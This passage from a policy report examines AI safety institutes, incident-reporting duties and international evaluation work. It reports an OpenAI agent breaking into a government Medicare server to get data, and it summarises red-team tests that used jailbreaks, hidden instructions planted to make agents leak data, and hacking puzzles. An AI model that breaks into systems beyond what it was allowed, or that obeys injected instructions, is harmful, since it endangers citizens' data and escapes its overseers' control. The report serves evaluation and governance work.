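Pre-release testing would probably not have helped either. The agent was running inside OpenAI on a model that the public couldn't use, and an institute normally sees a model only when the developer is preparing to release it. Testers might have found that similar models tended to break into websites when they couldn't get data any other way. This general warning would have been useful, but it wouldn't have told Services Australia that the agent had already accessed its server.

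The Australian institute isn't known to have helped discover the breach or fix the flaw. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", and Services Australia's own security staff confirmed the flaw with help from penetration testers. Frontier-model specialists would have been more useful for working out what the agent was trying to do and where else it might have gone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has confirmed its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

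The institute did contribute afterwards. On 24 September the government set up a rapid review of its response. The *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C) names the institute as one of four bodies that would work with the department on the review. It covered reporting duties, how agencies share information, and whether existing laws and penalties were adequate. A government without AI specialists would have found some of those questions difficult, though it could have hired specialists for the few weeks the review took.

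This is a harsh test for an institute that had existed for only a few months. A body with years of contact with OpenAI might have got a phone call in August, though there is no public sign that any did. OpenAI says it has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, but nothing suggests that countries with older institutes heard sooner.

### A legal duty would probably have brought the news sooner

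OpenAI wasn't obliged to tell Australia about the breach. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, but accepted that it should have told those affected much sooner. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

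If the law had required a developer to report within three days of discovering that its agent had broken into a government system, Australia would have known by 15 August at the latest, nearly four weeks earlier than it did. The law could also have specified who should receive the report, which might have saved most of the nine days in September. But the law wouldn't have helped during the weeks when OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, unless it also required the company to monitor its agents more closely.

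Four weeks is a long time to leave a flaw open on a government server. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said hackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw, and that AI had cut this to about 10 hours. His figures probably don't apply to every flaw, but anyone else who found this one could have exploited it while OpenAI was still gathering facts.

The duty to report would have to fall on the developer. A British bill will require serious cyberattacks to be reported within 24 hours, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, but that duty appears to apply to organisations that run essential services and to their suppliers. A similar law in Australia would not have helped in this case, because Services Australia hadn't noticed the break-in. The British government says it will also consider how to identify and report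 serious AI incidents and near misses.

Australia has promised to act but has not yet created a duty to report AI incidents. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, though it didn't publish the findings behind them. The third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule and no start date.

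The government plans to bring in AI legislation in 2027. It wants a new regulator that can impose penalties and evaluate models independently, and it expects to give some protection to companies that report on time. That protection could matter a good deal, because fear of a fine gives companies another reason not to report. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome a reporting duty.

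Enforcement would be the hard part, because a regulator in Canberra can't see inside OpenAI's systems and would rarely know about an incident the company had failed to report. The regulator could also receive more reports than it could handle. In October, OpenAI was using about 7,000 specialised processors to search some 50 petabytes of its own data for incidents, and government staff would have to separate the serious cases from the trivial ones.

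That work needs the kind of people an institute employs. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, makes a similar point with an example from the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The example supports having an institute, but those inspectors had laws to enforce, and UK AISI still has none.

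### Why goodwill works better for access than for incidents

The experience of 2026 is less encouraging about a legal right to access. The EU has a binding AI law, but its cybersecurity agency waited until September for a Mythos model. British testers had seen an earlier version in April, though Britain had no such law.

Developers volunteer their models for testing more readily than they report incidents, partly because they benefit when a competent institute tests their models. They get expert help with finding faults, and they can tell customers that a government body has examined the product. A developer that reports an incident mostly gets bad publicity, and perhaps a lawsuit.

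A middle power would also struggle to enforce a right of access to unreleased models. It could ban a company from selling a model there until the country's testers had seen it, but this threat is weak if the company doesn't plan to sell the model there. And if the US government told Anthropic to keep a model in the US, a British or German law demanding a copy would probably be no more effective than a supply contract.

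Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted and should put more effort into work that doesn't depend on it, including research on how to check developers' claims and how to identify and trace AI agents. A country only now founding an institute has even more reason to plan this way.

### Access is worth little without people who can use it

The tests that UK AISI published on 1 December show how much preparation goes into using a model well. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the part of the network that held the company's research.

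Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. The testers had valuable access because they could run the models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do.

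UK AISI acknowledged that the test network had automated protection but no human defenders, that it was much simpler than most real companies' networks, and that a configuration mistake had given the models a better starting position than intended. The National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI could now reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but still told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

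The institute also told Prime Minister Andy Burnham, in a letter on 29 November, that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day.

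If OpenAI had given the same models to a government with no test ready and no specialists, that government would have learned little more than any paying customer. An institute lets a country use access when a developer grants it, and probably makes developers more willing to grant it. But it gives the country no right to a model, and the American government can interrupt the arrangement at any time. For early warning of incidents, a better option is a law requiring developers to report them to a named recipient by a deadline, though governments will need some technical staff to understand the reports.

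## What the international network gives its members, and what outsiders lose

If developers are slow to report incidents, a government might hope to hear about them from other governments. The network of institutes began partly with that aim. When leaders meeting in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to form it, the UK government said that members would share what they knew about models' capabilities and risks, and would monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". A country outside a network that did this would miss a lot of that information.

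The network has since narrowed its work to finding out how to test AI models properly. It publishes its main conclusions, none of which are binding. So far, outsiders seem to have lost less than advocates of national institutes feared, but that could change if governments turn the network's methods into rules.

### How the network moved from sharing warnings to improving tests

The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) names eleven parties: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. At the same summit, a wider group of 27 countries and the EU issued a separate statement. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reports that this group expected institutes to share best practice and the datasets they use for testing,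 and to write safety-testing guidelines that work across borders.

The network dates from November 2024. Its ten members are the Seoul parties other than Germany and Italy, plus Kenya. Their mission statement, which appears in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, sets four priorities, including research, testing and guidance. Members "plan to" work towards common practices. They will share results "as appropriate" and in line with their own mandates, so a member can withhold an alarming result without breaking its commitments.

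In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and confirmed its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became the network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a response to the pace of AI development. Adam Beaumont, then UK AISI's interim director, said the focus would be on helping partners develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI". The announcement doesn't mention incident monitoring.

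Members may still warn one another in private. No member is known to have warned Australia about the Medicare breach, though the other members may not have known about it.

The first product of the new focus, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026), sets out eight points on which members agree. They include recommendations that few competent testers would dispute: evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, say how uncertain the results are, and write the main findings so that a non-specialist can understand them.

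The members left the harder questions open. They hadn't agreed on which measurements to prioritise when money is short, how much to publish about a dangerous capability, or how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. They also disagreed about whether every evaluation should start from a theory of how what it measures could lead to harm. Singapore, Canada and France later published papers on three of these questions, which shows that members with much smaller institutes than Britain's can at least propose first answers.

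### The first guidance covers the easiest tests

In July 2026 the members met again in Seoul and completed their first full guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They wrote it for testers who are independent of the developer. It covers tests in which software, often another language model, grades the answers.

Suppose institutes in Ottawa and Tokyo both want to know which of two models is better at chemistry. Under the guidance, they would first define exactly which ability they mean. They would then look for an existing test, check that it isn't so easy that all the leading models score nearly the same, and consider whether the models might have seen the questions in training.

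Both institutes would then grade every model by the same rules. They might prompt models differently, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look less capable than it is. They would record any change they made to the prompts during testing and its effect on the score. People would check a representative sample of the software's grades.

If the two institutes still got different scores after all that, careless testing would be a less likely cause. This helps anyone who reads the results, including officials in countries outside the network.

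The document doesn't cover attacks on a model's safeguards, so it wouldn't apply to UK AISI's attempt to get anthrax instructions from a chatbot. It mostly leaves AI agents to other guides, although agents caused the best-known incidents of 2026. It also excludes studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, and doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret a result.

Beginning with automated tests makes sense because new evaluators will probably run those first. The AI Security Institute says members will next work on common problems in evaluation, especially of agents. Guidance on agents could matter much more, and a country that wants a say in it would need to get involved soon.

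### Countries don't need a working institute to join

Past admissions don't follow an obvious rule. Kenya joined with only a plan for an institute, and Australia belonged for more than a year before it founded one. Germany and Italy take part only through the EU.

Having an institute does not guarantee membership in the network. India has one but is not a member. Existing members presumably have to approve new ones, and if so, diplomacy matters at least as much as technical skill. A government that wants an institute mainly to join the network should ask about membership before founding one.

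Members take part in drafting the guidance. They can also join joint tests, hear about problems that nobody has written up yet, and get to know their counterparts elsewhere. The meeting in San Diego also included technical workshops with researchers and AI companies. For a new institute with five or ten staff, those contacts may be more useful than the documents.

Members and outsiders can download the same network documents for free. UK AISI put the February consensus on its website, and Singapore's institute hosts the July guidance, which expressly considers the needs of businesses and governments outside the network. But an official in a non-member country such as Israel has no one to call when the text is unclear and no influence over the next version.

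Members' influence is hard to judge. The February consensus doesn't record which member proposed which point, so outsiders can't see what Kenya added or failed to get. The July guidance gives better evidence of Singapore's influence. It refers testers to a Singaporean guide to testing AI applications and to Moonshot, a Singaporean testing tool, alongside UK AISI's software, Inspect. Singapore's influence probably came more from building things other testers could use than from attending.

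### From a test method to a condition of trade

The argument for a seat at the table assumes that today's technical advice may become tomorrow's trade rule. That can happen in three steps.

First, testers agree on a method. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), then turns the method into a formal standard, with requirements precise enough for a laboratory to check. Finally, a government writes the standard into law, or buyers demand it in contracts.

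If a Canadian hospital's tender for a medical chatbot requires a certificate under a particular standard, a Korean company that wants to bid needs a laboratory whose certificates Canada accepts. A Korean laboratory that already uses the method could test the chatbot in Korea. A company from a country without such a laboratory would have to pay for tests abroad or lose the contract. World Trade Organization rules can strengthen this effect, because under them governments are expected to base technical regulations for goods on international standards where suitable ones exist. It is less clear how those rules apply to AI services sold over the internet.

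The network's work is still near the start of this route.

| Stage | Progress by late 2026 | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | The network published eight in February 2026 | Ten members, after talks with companies and researchers |
| Detailed guidance | The network completed its first document in July 2026, on automated tests only | Ten members |
| Formal standard | None known to rest on the network's guidance | National standards bodies, companies and other experts |
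| Law or condition of purchase | None known to require the network's methods | Legislators, regulators and buyers |

The United States has its own way of turning methods into standards. NIST, the parent agency of the American centre, runs a consortium of outside organisations that began in 2023 with more than 280 members. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that one of the consortium's groups will write "zero drafts", or early versions of standards, on how to test AI systems. The group will submit these to the private-sector bodies that write the final standards, so American drafts could become standards without passing through the network. NIST says the consortium will also promote the use of AI developed in the United States.

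The EU has a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. It requires their evaluations to measure what they are meant to measure and to produce results that apply outside the test and can be reproduced. The code was already in place when the network published its guidance, which mentions this requirement in a footnote. So in this instance a large market's rules shaped the discussion among testers, rather than the other way round. A middle power with a small market can't expect its own laws to have the same effect.

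Outsiders also get another chance to take part through ISO, whose members are national standards bodies, including those of India and China. A country could miss every meeting of the network and still vote on an ISO standard. But it would probably find a draft harder to change once ten governments had agreed on the main ideas, especially if their testers had used those ideas for years. Outsiders would mainly lose the chance to join the debate early, which would matter most to countries whose companies hope to export AI products.

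### India is outside, but it hosted the members

India is the best test of whether being outside the network hurts a country, because it has an institute, a large technology industry and an obvious interest in international rules.

India was not a founding member of the network because it was not a party to the Seoul statement and announced its institute about two months after the network was founded. It is unclear why India is still outside. It may never have applied, the members may not have invited it, or it may care less about membership because its institute works mostly on domestic problems.

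The February consensus says evaluations should take account of different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently in different places. The July guidance has no separate section on this. If India had been involved in writing it, it might have asked for more on languages, since its constitution lists 22.

This loss is plausible, but it rests on a guess about what India would have wanted. India isn't known to have objected to the guidance, and an Indian delegate might not have changed it, since Singapore and Kenya also have several widely used languages. India is also free to ignore the network's advice or write its own. An outside government has little reason to fight over a document it doesn't have to follow, which may be why it's hard to find a network decision that has harmed anyone.

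India had other ways to exert influence, such as hosting the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where the members planned to compare their methods on real uses of AI and agree on their next priorities. The AI ministers of Canada and Norway also met there on 19 February, according to the Norwegian government. A host can choose whom to invite and what to present to them. This gives it broader influence than a seat in a technical working group does, though the influence fades once the summit moves to another country.

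### China's absence is a different problem

China has also been outside the network from the start. Unlike most countries in this debate, it builds advanced models, so its absence matters to the network as well as to China. Chinese testers aren't there to find faults in the shared methods, and Chinese developers have less reason to use those methods. Members can still run their tests on Chinese open-weight models, but they can't expect a Chinese lab to explain an odd result.

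China would probably find it hard to join even if it wanted to. NIST says the American centre takes part in the network partly to "counter authoritarian influence", which is hard to reconcile with Chinese membership. It is also unclear whether Beijing has ever asked to join.

Superpowers can discuss AI with each other outside the network. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns in September, shortly before a summit between their leaders. The United States has a strong reason to talk to China about AI whatever groups China belongs to, but no comparable reason to set up a special channel with Israel or Norway. Those countries therefore have more to gain from a group like the network than China does.

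### The United States uses the network to promote its own approach

NIST says the American centre takes part in the network to counter authoritarian influence and to encourage technical practices that promote innovation and "reflect American values". It credits the centre with founding the network and says the February consensus reflects much of the centre's work, including its draft guidance on automated tests.

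Britain coordinates the network, but the members started from the American draft, NIST AI 800-2, when they wrote the July guidance. The guidance says that it builds on that draft and repeatedly refers readers to it for more detail.

That needn't be bad for anyone else. Error estimates and good records are as useful to other countries as they are to the United States. National interests are more likely to clash over what a result means. Suppose the members agreed that a model which completes a certain cyberattack is too dangerous to sell without further safeguards. European legislators could put that threshold into law, but the American centre has instructions to guard against burdensome foreign rules on American technology.

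The July guidance avoids this problem because it leaves out the interpretation of results. The members may have done so just to finish a first document on a manageable subject. But if they try to agree on danger levels, the American centre will have a reason to resist, and the network cannot force it to comply by majority vote.

American membership is still valuable. The American centre has its own relationships with the frontier labs, and a shared method would matter much less if the country with the most advanced models rejected it. But the United States can join the network's technical meetings and still put its own security first elsewhere. Britain's role as coordinator evidently gave it no special protection in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI.

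An outsider that wants to change the technical methods may also have a more direct route. NIST released its draft for public comment before the network wrote its guidance. A testing team in Bengaluru or Tel Aviv with the expertise to spot a flaw could have written to NIST without a seat in the network. If NIST had accepted the correction, it might have reached the network's guidance too.

### Finland and Norway set an agenda without institutes

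Finland and Norway, which have no seats of their own in the network, made one of the year's most prominent calls for testing. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the joint appeal on 21 September 2026, just before world leaders gathered at the United Nations. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text and names the first 22 signatories, who came from 20 countries and the European Commission.

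The signatories' proposals went well beyond anything the network had agreed. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when AI capabilities crossed certain thresholds.

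Support for the call didn't follow membership of the network.

| Position in the network | First signatories | Not among them |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU (through the Commission's president) | Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, United States |
| Represented only through the EU | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Spain | Italy, Poland and others |
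| Outside | Bahrain, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Norway, South Africa, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | China, India and others |

Half of the network's members signed at once. Most of the countries that signed have no confirmed national institute, so a government evidently doesn't need its own testers to demand testing of frontier models.

The call also had little immediate effect. It isn't binding, doesn't create a UN agency and doesn't specify which capabilities should trigger action (Hindustan Times, 2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed it, but governments would still have to negotiate all the details. Its two authors also had different next steps in mind. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, citing Politico, reports that Stubb preferred something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, within the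 UN if possible, while Støre hoped the G7 and G20 would take up the subject because they were more focused.

Testers would become useful in those negotiations. To turn "mandatory testing" from a phrase in a declaration into a rule, negotiators have to decide which tests count, who is qualified to run them, and how much access is enough. A Norwegian delegation could rely on British advice on these questions, but it would have to trust that British and Norwegian interests were the same. The call seems to reflect this difficulty, because it asks governments to ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

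### The Paris Call gives the network's methods a wider role

Seven weeks later, France hosted a meeting of governments and AI companies that produced another declaration. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that the framework will build on the network's work and other sources. It will focus particularly on cyberattacks; nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons; and loss of control over AI.

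Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the Paris Call (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Of the six countries, France and Canada are members of the network, Finland and the Netherlands take part through the EU, and Norway and Bahrain are outside it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but did not sign either.

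Norway and Bahrain are now helping to decide where the network's methods should apply, although they had no formal seat when the members wrote those methods. If the common framework develops, they may be able to shape it directly, but its technical starting point will be documents that other governments have already agreed on.

The Paris Call could also reduce the advantage of membership. Its signatories promised to publish evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, except for sensitive findings. They also promised better early warning of serious incidents and agreed to study a special mechanism for international cooperation. If they keep these promises, an official anywhere could compare test results that are now scattered across reports or never published, though the most worrying results would probably stay private, as they do now.

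It is too early to count on any of this. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacked means of enforcement. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French government's announcement included no timetable or penalties. The same article says Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchange but stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Japan has been in the network from the start, so working on common tests has evidently not led its members to want common rules.

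### Britain offers its help to members and non-members

Britain has been trying to bring the middle powers together since at least April 2026. UK AISI's tests of Mythos had just attracted attention abroad, and Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from them. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that she named France, Germany and Canada as partners and promised that guidance on evaluations would follow in July. The network completed its guidance that month.

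Kendall also said that this work should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States. That concern may help explain why Britain wasn't among the first signatories of the September call. Britain may have wanted to protect its access to American models and remain acceptable to Washington as a broker. The British government hasn't confirmed this, and it may instead have objected to the text or preferred its own initiative.

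In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Andy Burnham wants to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. At the Paris meeting, Burnham offered UK AISI's expertise to the common effort. The G20 includes China and India as well as the United States, so an agreement there could reach countries that the network doesn't. It would also be much harder to get, because President Trump has strongly opposed AI safety measures.

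Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help middle powers coordinate while building a leading role for itself in AI security. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, similarly called in a speech at Chatham House for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern secure, democratic technology. Canada belongs to the network, signed the September call and had already made a separate agreement with Norway, so he doesn't seem to expect the network to be enough on its own.

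Britain's separate agreements are especially useful to countries outside the network. UK AISI's *UK-Germany Joint Statement on advanced AI safety and security* describes a plan to work together to understand and manage the risks of advanced AI, although Germany has no seat of its own in the network. Britain has also agreed to explore cooperation with Norway. Through a direct agreement, a smaller country can arrange what it most needs, such as staff exchanges or help with a particular test, without waiting for ten members to agree.

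UK AISI can't help everyone, however, because training foreign teams takes staff time away from its own tests. Britain will probably give the most help to partners that can offer something in return, perhaps a test in another language or a specialist it can't find at home. A government without an institute can still be such a partner if it has a few good testers in a cyber agency or a university.

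## What a small institute can find out with limited money and access

Few of the countries that want UK AISI's help have anything like its money or access. A small institute can still find out things nobody else has published, but mostly about its own country's languages and the AI systems its government uses. If it studied what the latest models can do more broadly, it would largely repeat work that its ministers could read for free.

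The best evidence comes from joint tests by members of the network. The AI Security Institute counts three. The first two took place in November 2024 and February 2025, and the members published the results of the third, on AI agents, in July 2025. Institutes in countries that import their frontier models did much of the work in the second and third.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), and every other member except the United States took part.

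*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists 46 contributors and describes how teams tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Both are open-weight, so the teams didn't need a developer's permission. They started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules), and translated most of them into nine other languages, including French, Mandarin Chinese, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore's institute ran the main tests. Another model graded the responses, and people who knew each language checked its grades.

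On average, the human graders found 85% of one model's responses acceptable and 74% of the other's. Results in most other languages were slightly worse than in English. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one model gave an acceptable response only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

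Both models are old, so these percentages are a poor guide to the products people use in late 2026. The general result wasn't new either, and a government could have learned it from either of two earlier papers without hiring anyone. *All Languages Matter* (2023) compared ten languages and found a significant gap in safety between English and the rest. *S-Eval* (2024) found that models were less safe in languages with less training data.

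The members learned how particular models performed, which outsiders can't look up. Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model got which results, and the report on the third exercise doesn't name its models at all. Singapore's testers know which model was much easier to trick than the other, but a bank in Tel Aviv reading the published results can't tell which one to avoid.

### Automatic graders missed many bad responses

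Grading responses with a model saves a small institute time and money, but the automatic grader disagreed with human graders on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15%).

In the Japanese institute's results, human graders found 81 of one model's 400 responses to a set of Japanese prompts unacceptable. The automatic grader caught 41 of these, and only 11 of the second model's 30 unacceptable responses. It never rejected a response that people had accepted, so anything it flagged was worth checking, but a pass was weak evidence that a response was acceptable.

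Disagreements between the automatic grader and the human grader usually came from responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The automatic grader accepted the response because of the warning, but the human grader thought it encouraged the test.

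The human graders weren't entirely consistent either. Four Korean reviewers disagreed significantly over several responses, and sometimes a reviewer changed their mind on rereading a response. In one case, French and English graders read similar responses about defeating copyright protection, but only the French grader thought the instructions were detailed enough to use. A single native speaker graded all the Telugu responses.

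### Agents were harder to test than chatbots

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which involved the same nine members and 70 named contributors. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The teams gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and simulated tools for jobs such as reading files or sending money.

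Some of the tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction to steal data. A third group were harmless requests that a careless agent could handle badly, such as posting tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password.

One agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed between 14% and 35%. These rates don't measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't work the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in a technical failure.

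The two automatic graders did worse than the one in the second exercise. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Some errors were much larger than these averages. Japan's institute looked at 25 English tasks with hidden instructions to leak information. On these, an automatic grader was too harsh on one agent, passing it 28% of the time when people passed it 84% of the time. On harmless tasks, the same grader was too lenient on the other agent, passing it 72% of the time when people passed it 28% of the time.

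UK AISI led the other half of the exercise, on hacking. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the AI Office ran these tests with two other members, Britain and Australia. They gave two open models 119 hacking puzzles and allowed ten attempts at each.

Doubling the amount of text that the models could read and write during an attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (small chunks of text), barely improved their success. A team with little money could save a good deal by first finding the point where more tokens stop helping, although more capable models may make better use of them.

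The other result was that the tests themselves had faults. Technical problems, such as missing files, turned up in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A team that didn't read the records would have concluded that the models were worse at hacking than they were.

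### What the smaller institutes found

In the Canadian team's tests, one agent appeared to protect sensitive information better in Farsi than in English, by about 8 percentage points. The team read the agents' step-by-step records and found that the agents were less capable in Farsi, rather than more careful. They had many more failed tool calls in Farsi, and when they went along with a harmful request, they often finished the job in English but got only partway in Farsi. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

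UK AISI isn't known to have tested agents in Farsi on its own, so this was probably new to it. The lesson also applies well beyond Farsi, because any weak agent can look safe simply by failing at its tasks.

Japan and South Korea found that attacks worked better in their own languages. Attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English. The Korean team examined 127 cases where an attack worked in Korean or English but not both. The attack worked in Korean in 98 cases and in English in 29. The broad pattern was already known, but these details were new, and a larger institute that tested only in English would have missed them.

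South Korea also repeated the agent tests at 11 settings of "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant difference for the agent it tested. But the hacking team found that one of its models did worse at higher temperatures, so other testers can't safely skip this check.

Singapore contributed mainly by organising the language tests and putting the software and test questions online. Its staff also showed how a translation can spoil a test. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a more neutral word for "copy", which affected the response. A Canadian grader noticed that a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* was also flawed, because T.S. Eliot's work is no longer under copyright in Canada. A larger institute could easily have overlooked these faults in the shared tests.

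Australia's findings were more modest. Its team tested the models in Mandarin Chinese and found that both objected to taking revenge on drug buyers who hadn't paid, but not to selling the drugs. This is a useful example of a weak safeguard, though larger institutes probably learned little from it. Australia ran the tests about a year before its institute opened, with help from researchers at Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO. For such tests, a country evidently needs skilled people more than an institute.

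These five countries mostly found things where larger institutes hadn't looked. None is publicly known to have found a dangerous ability that UK AISI had missed when testing the same leading model.

India, which is outside the network, got some of this work without paying for it. Canada tested the models in Telugu, and Singapore tested agents in Hindi. But some of the Telugu prompts had been translated from Japanese into English and then into Telugu, so a mistake in the English could carry over. One model also answered Telugu prompts mostly in English. An Indian team could have written better prompts and used more than one grader. Neither exercise covered German, Hebrew or Norwegian, so countries that use those languages can't rely on others to test in them.

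### What an institute can test without permission

An institute can test three kinds of systems without the developer's consent: open-weight models, products on public sale, and systems that the state buys. The tools for this work are mostly free. UK AISI released Inspect, its testing software, in May 2024. Anyone can use it under an open licence, and it comes with more than 100 ready-made evaluations, according to hey.paris, a blog that has compared Australia's institute with its British and American counterparts. The hacking team in the third exercise also borrowed statistical software from UK AISI and a set of puzzles that the American centre had adapted.

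Open-weight models allow the most thorough tests. A team can run a model on its own computers, repeat a test as often as it likes, and remove the safeguards to see what the model can do without them. The results matter to any country where firms or criminals use these models.

Running a ready-made test on a well-known model teaches a government very little, because someone has often already published the score and the questions may have been in the model's training data. The network's July guidance warns that testers who automate their grading may gradually favour whatever a machine can score easily. A small institute adds more by writing its own questions, for instance about how to claim a local benefit or which medicines the country's health service provides.

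Testers using publicly sold products see what ordinary users see. They can check whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice in Korean or helps someone impersonate a bank. They have less control than with an open-weight model because the company can change the product at any time, and its terms of use may forbid attempts to break the safeguards.

The third kind of testing is probably the best use of a small institute. A government that buys an AI system can make testing a condition of the contract and ask for records of how the system reached its answers. hey.paris lists questions that no Australian institution could answer when the institute was announced and that foreign institutes are unlikely to answer, such as how AI systems in government services handle Indigenous names, regional accents and local rules.

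Another objection in the blog is that testing a model after its worldwide release is "less prevention than documentation". This objection is less convincing for government services than for hacking skills. A model may have been on sale for a year before a tax office connects it to citizens' records, and a test in that office can still prevent harm.

### What these tests miss

An institute without special access can't examine a model before release, so it can't warn its government about the model in advance. Even Britain can lose that access, but it has at least had the chance to prepare.

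Tests of closed models also don't show what the models can do with their safeguards off. If a commercial chatbot refuses a tester's request to plan an attack on a water company, the tester still doesn't know whether the model could have planned it. Someone who gets around the safeguards or steals the model may find out first. UK AISI could answer this question for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI let it run the model without its usual safeguards.

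Open-weight models are only a partial substitute for access to closed models, because the best open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones. By testing them, a small institute may learn a lot about what criminals can do today but still have to rely on UK AISI or the developers to learn what criminals might do next year.

### What a small budget buys

The calculation below uses the A$29.9 million that Australia committed to its institute to illustrate roughly what such a body can afford. The four-year period, the staffing and most of the rates are assumptions. The staff costs use the Institute for Progress's multiplier of 1.8 for American government employees. The computing price is $168, the cost of a typical attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra in UK AISI's simulated company network.

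| Item | Assumption | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | A$29.9m spread evenly over four years | A$7.48m |
| Staff | 15 people on an average of A$180,000, at 1.8 times salary | A$4.86m |
| Other costs | Secure computers, translation, contractors and travel | A$1.00m |
| Left for running tests | Budget minus staff and other costs | A$1.62m |
| Computing for one large evaluation | 40 tasks, ten attempts each, at US$168 an attempt and A$1.50 to the US dollar | A$100,800 per evaluation |
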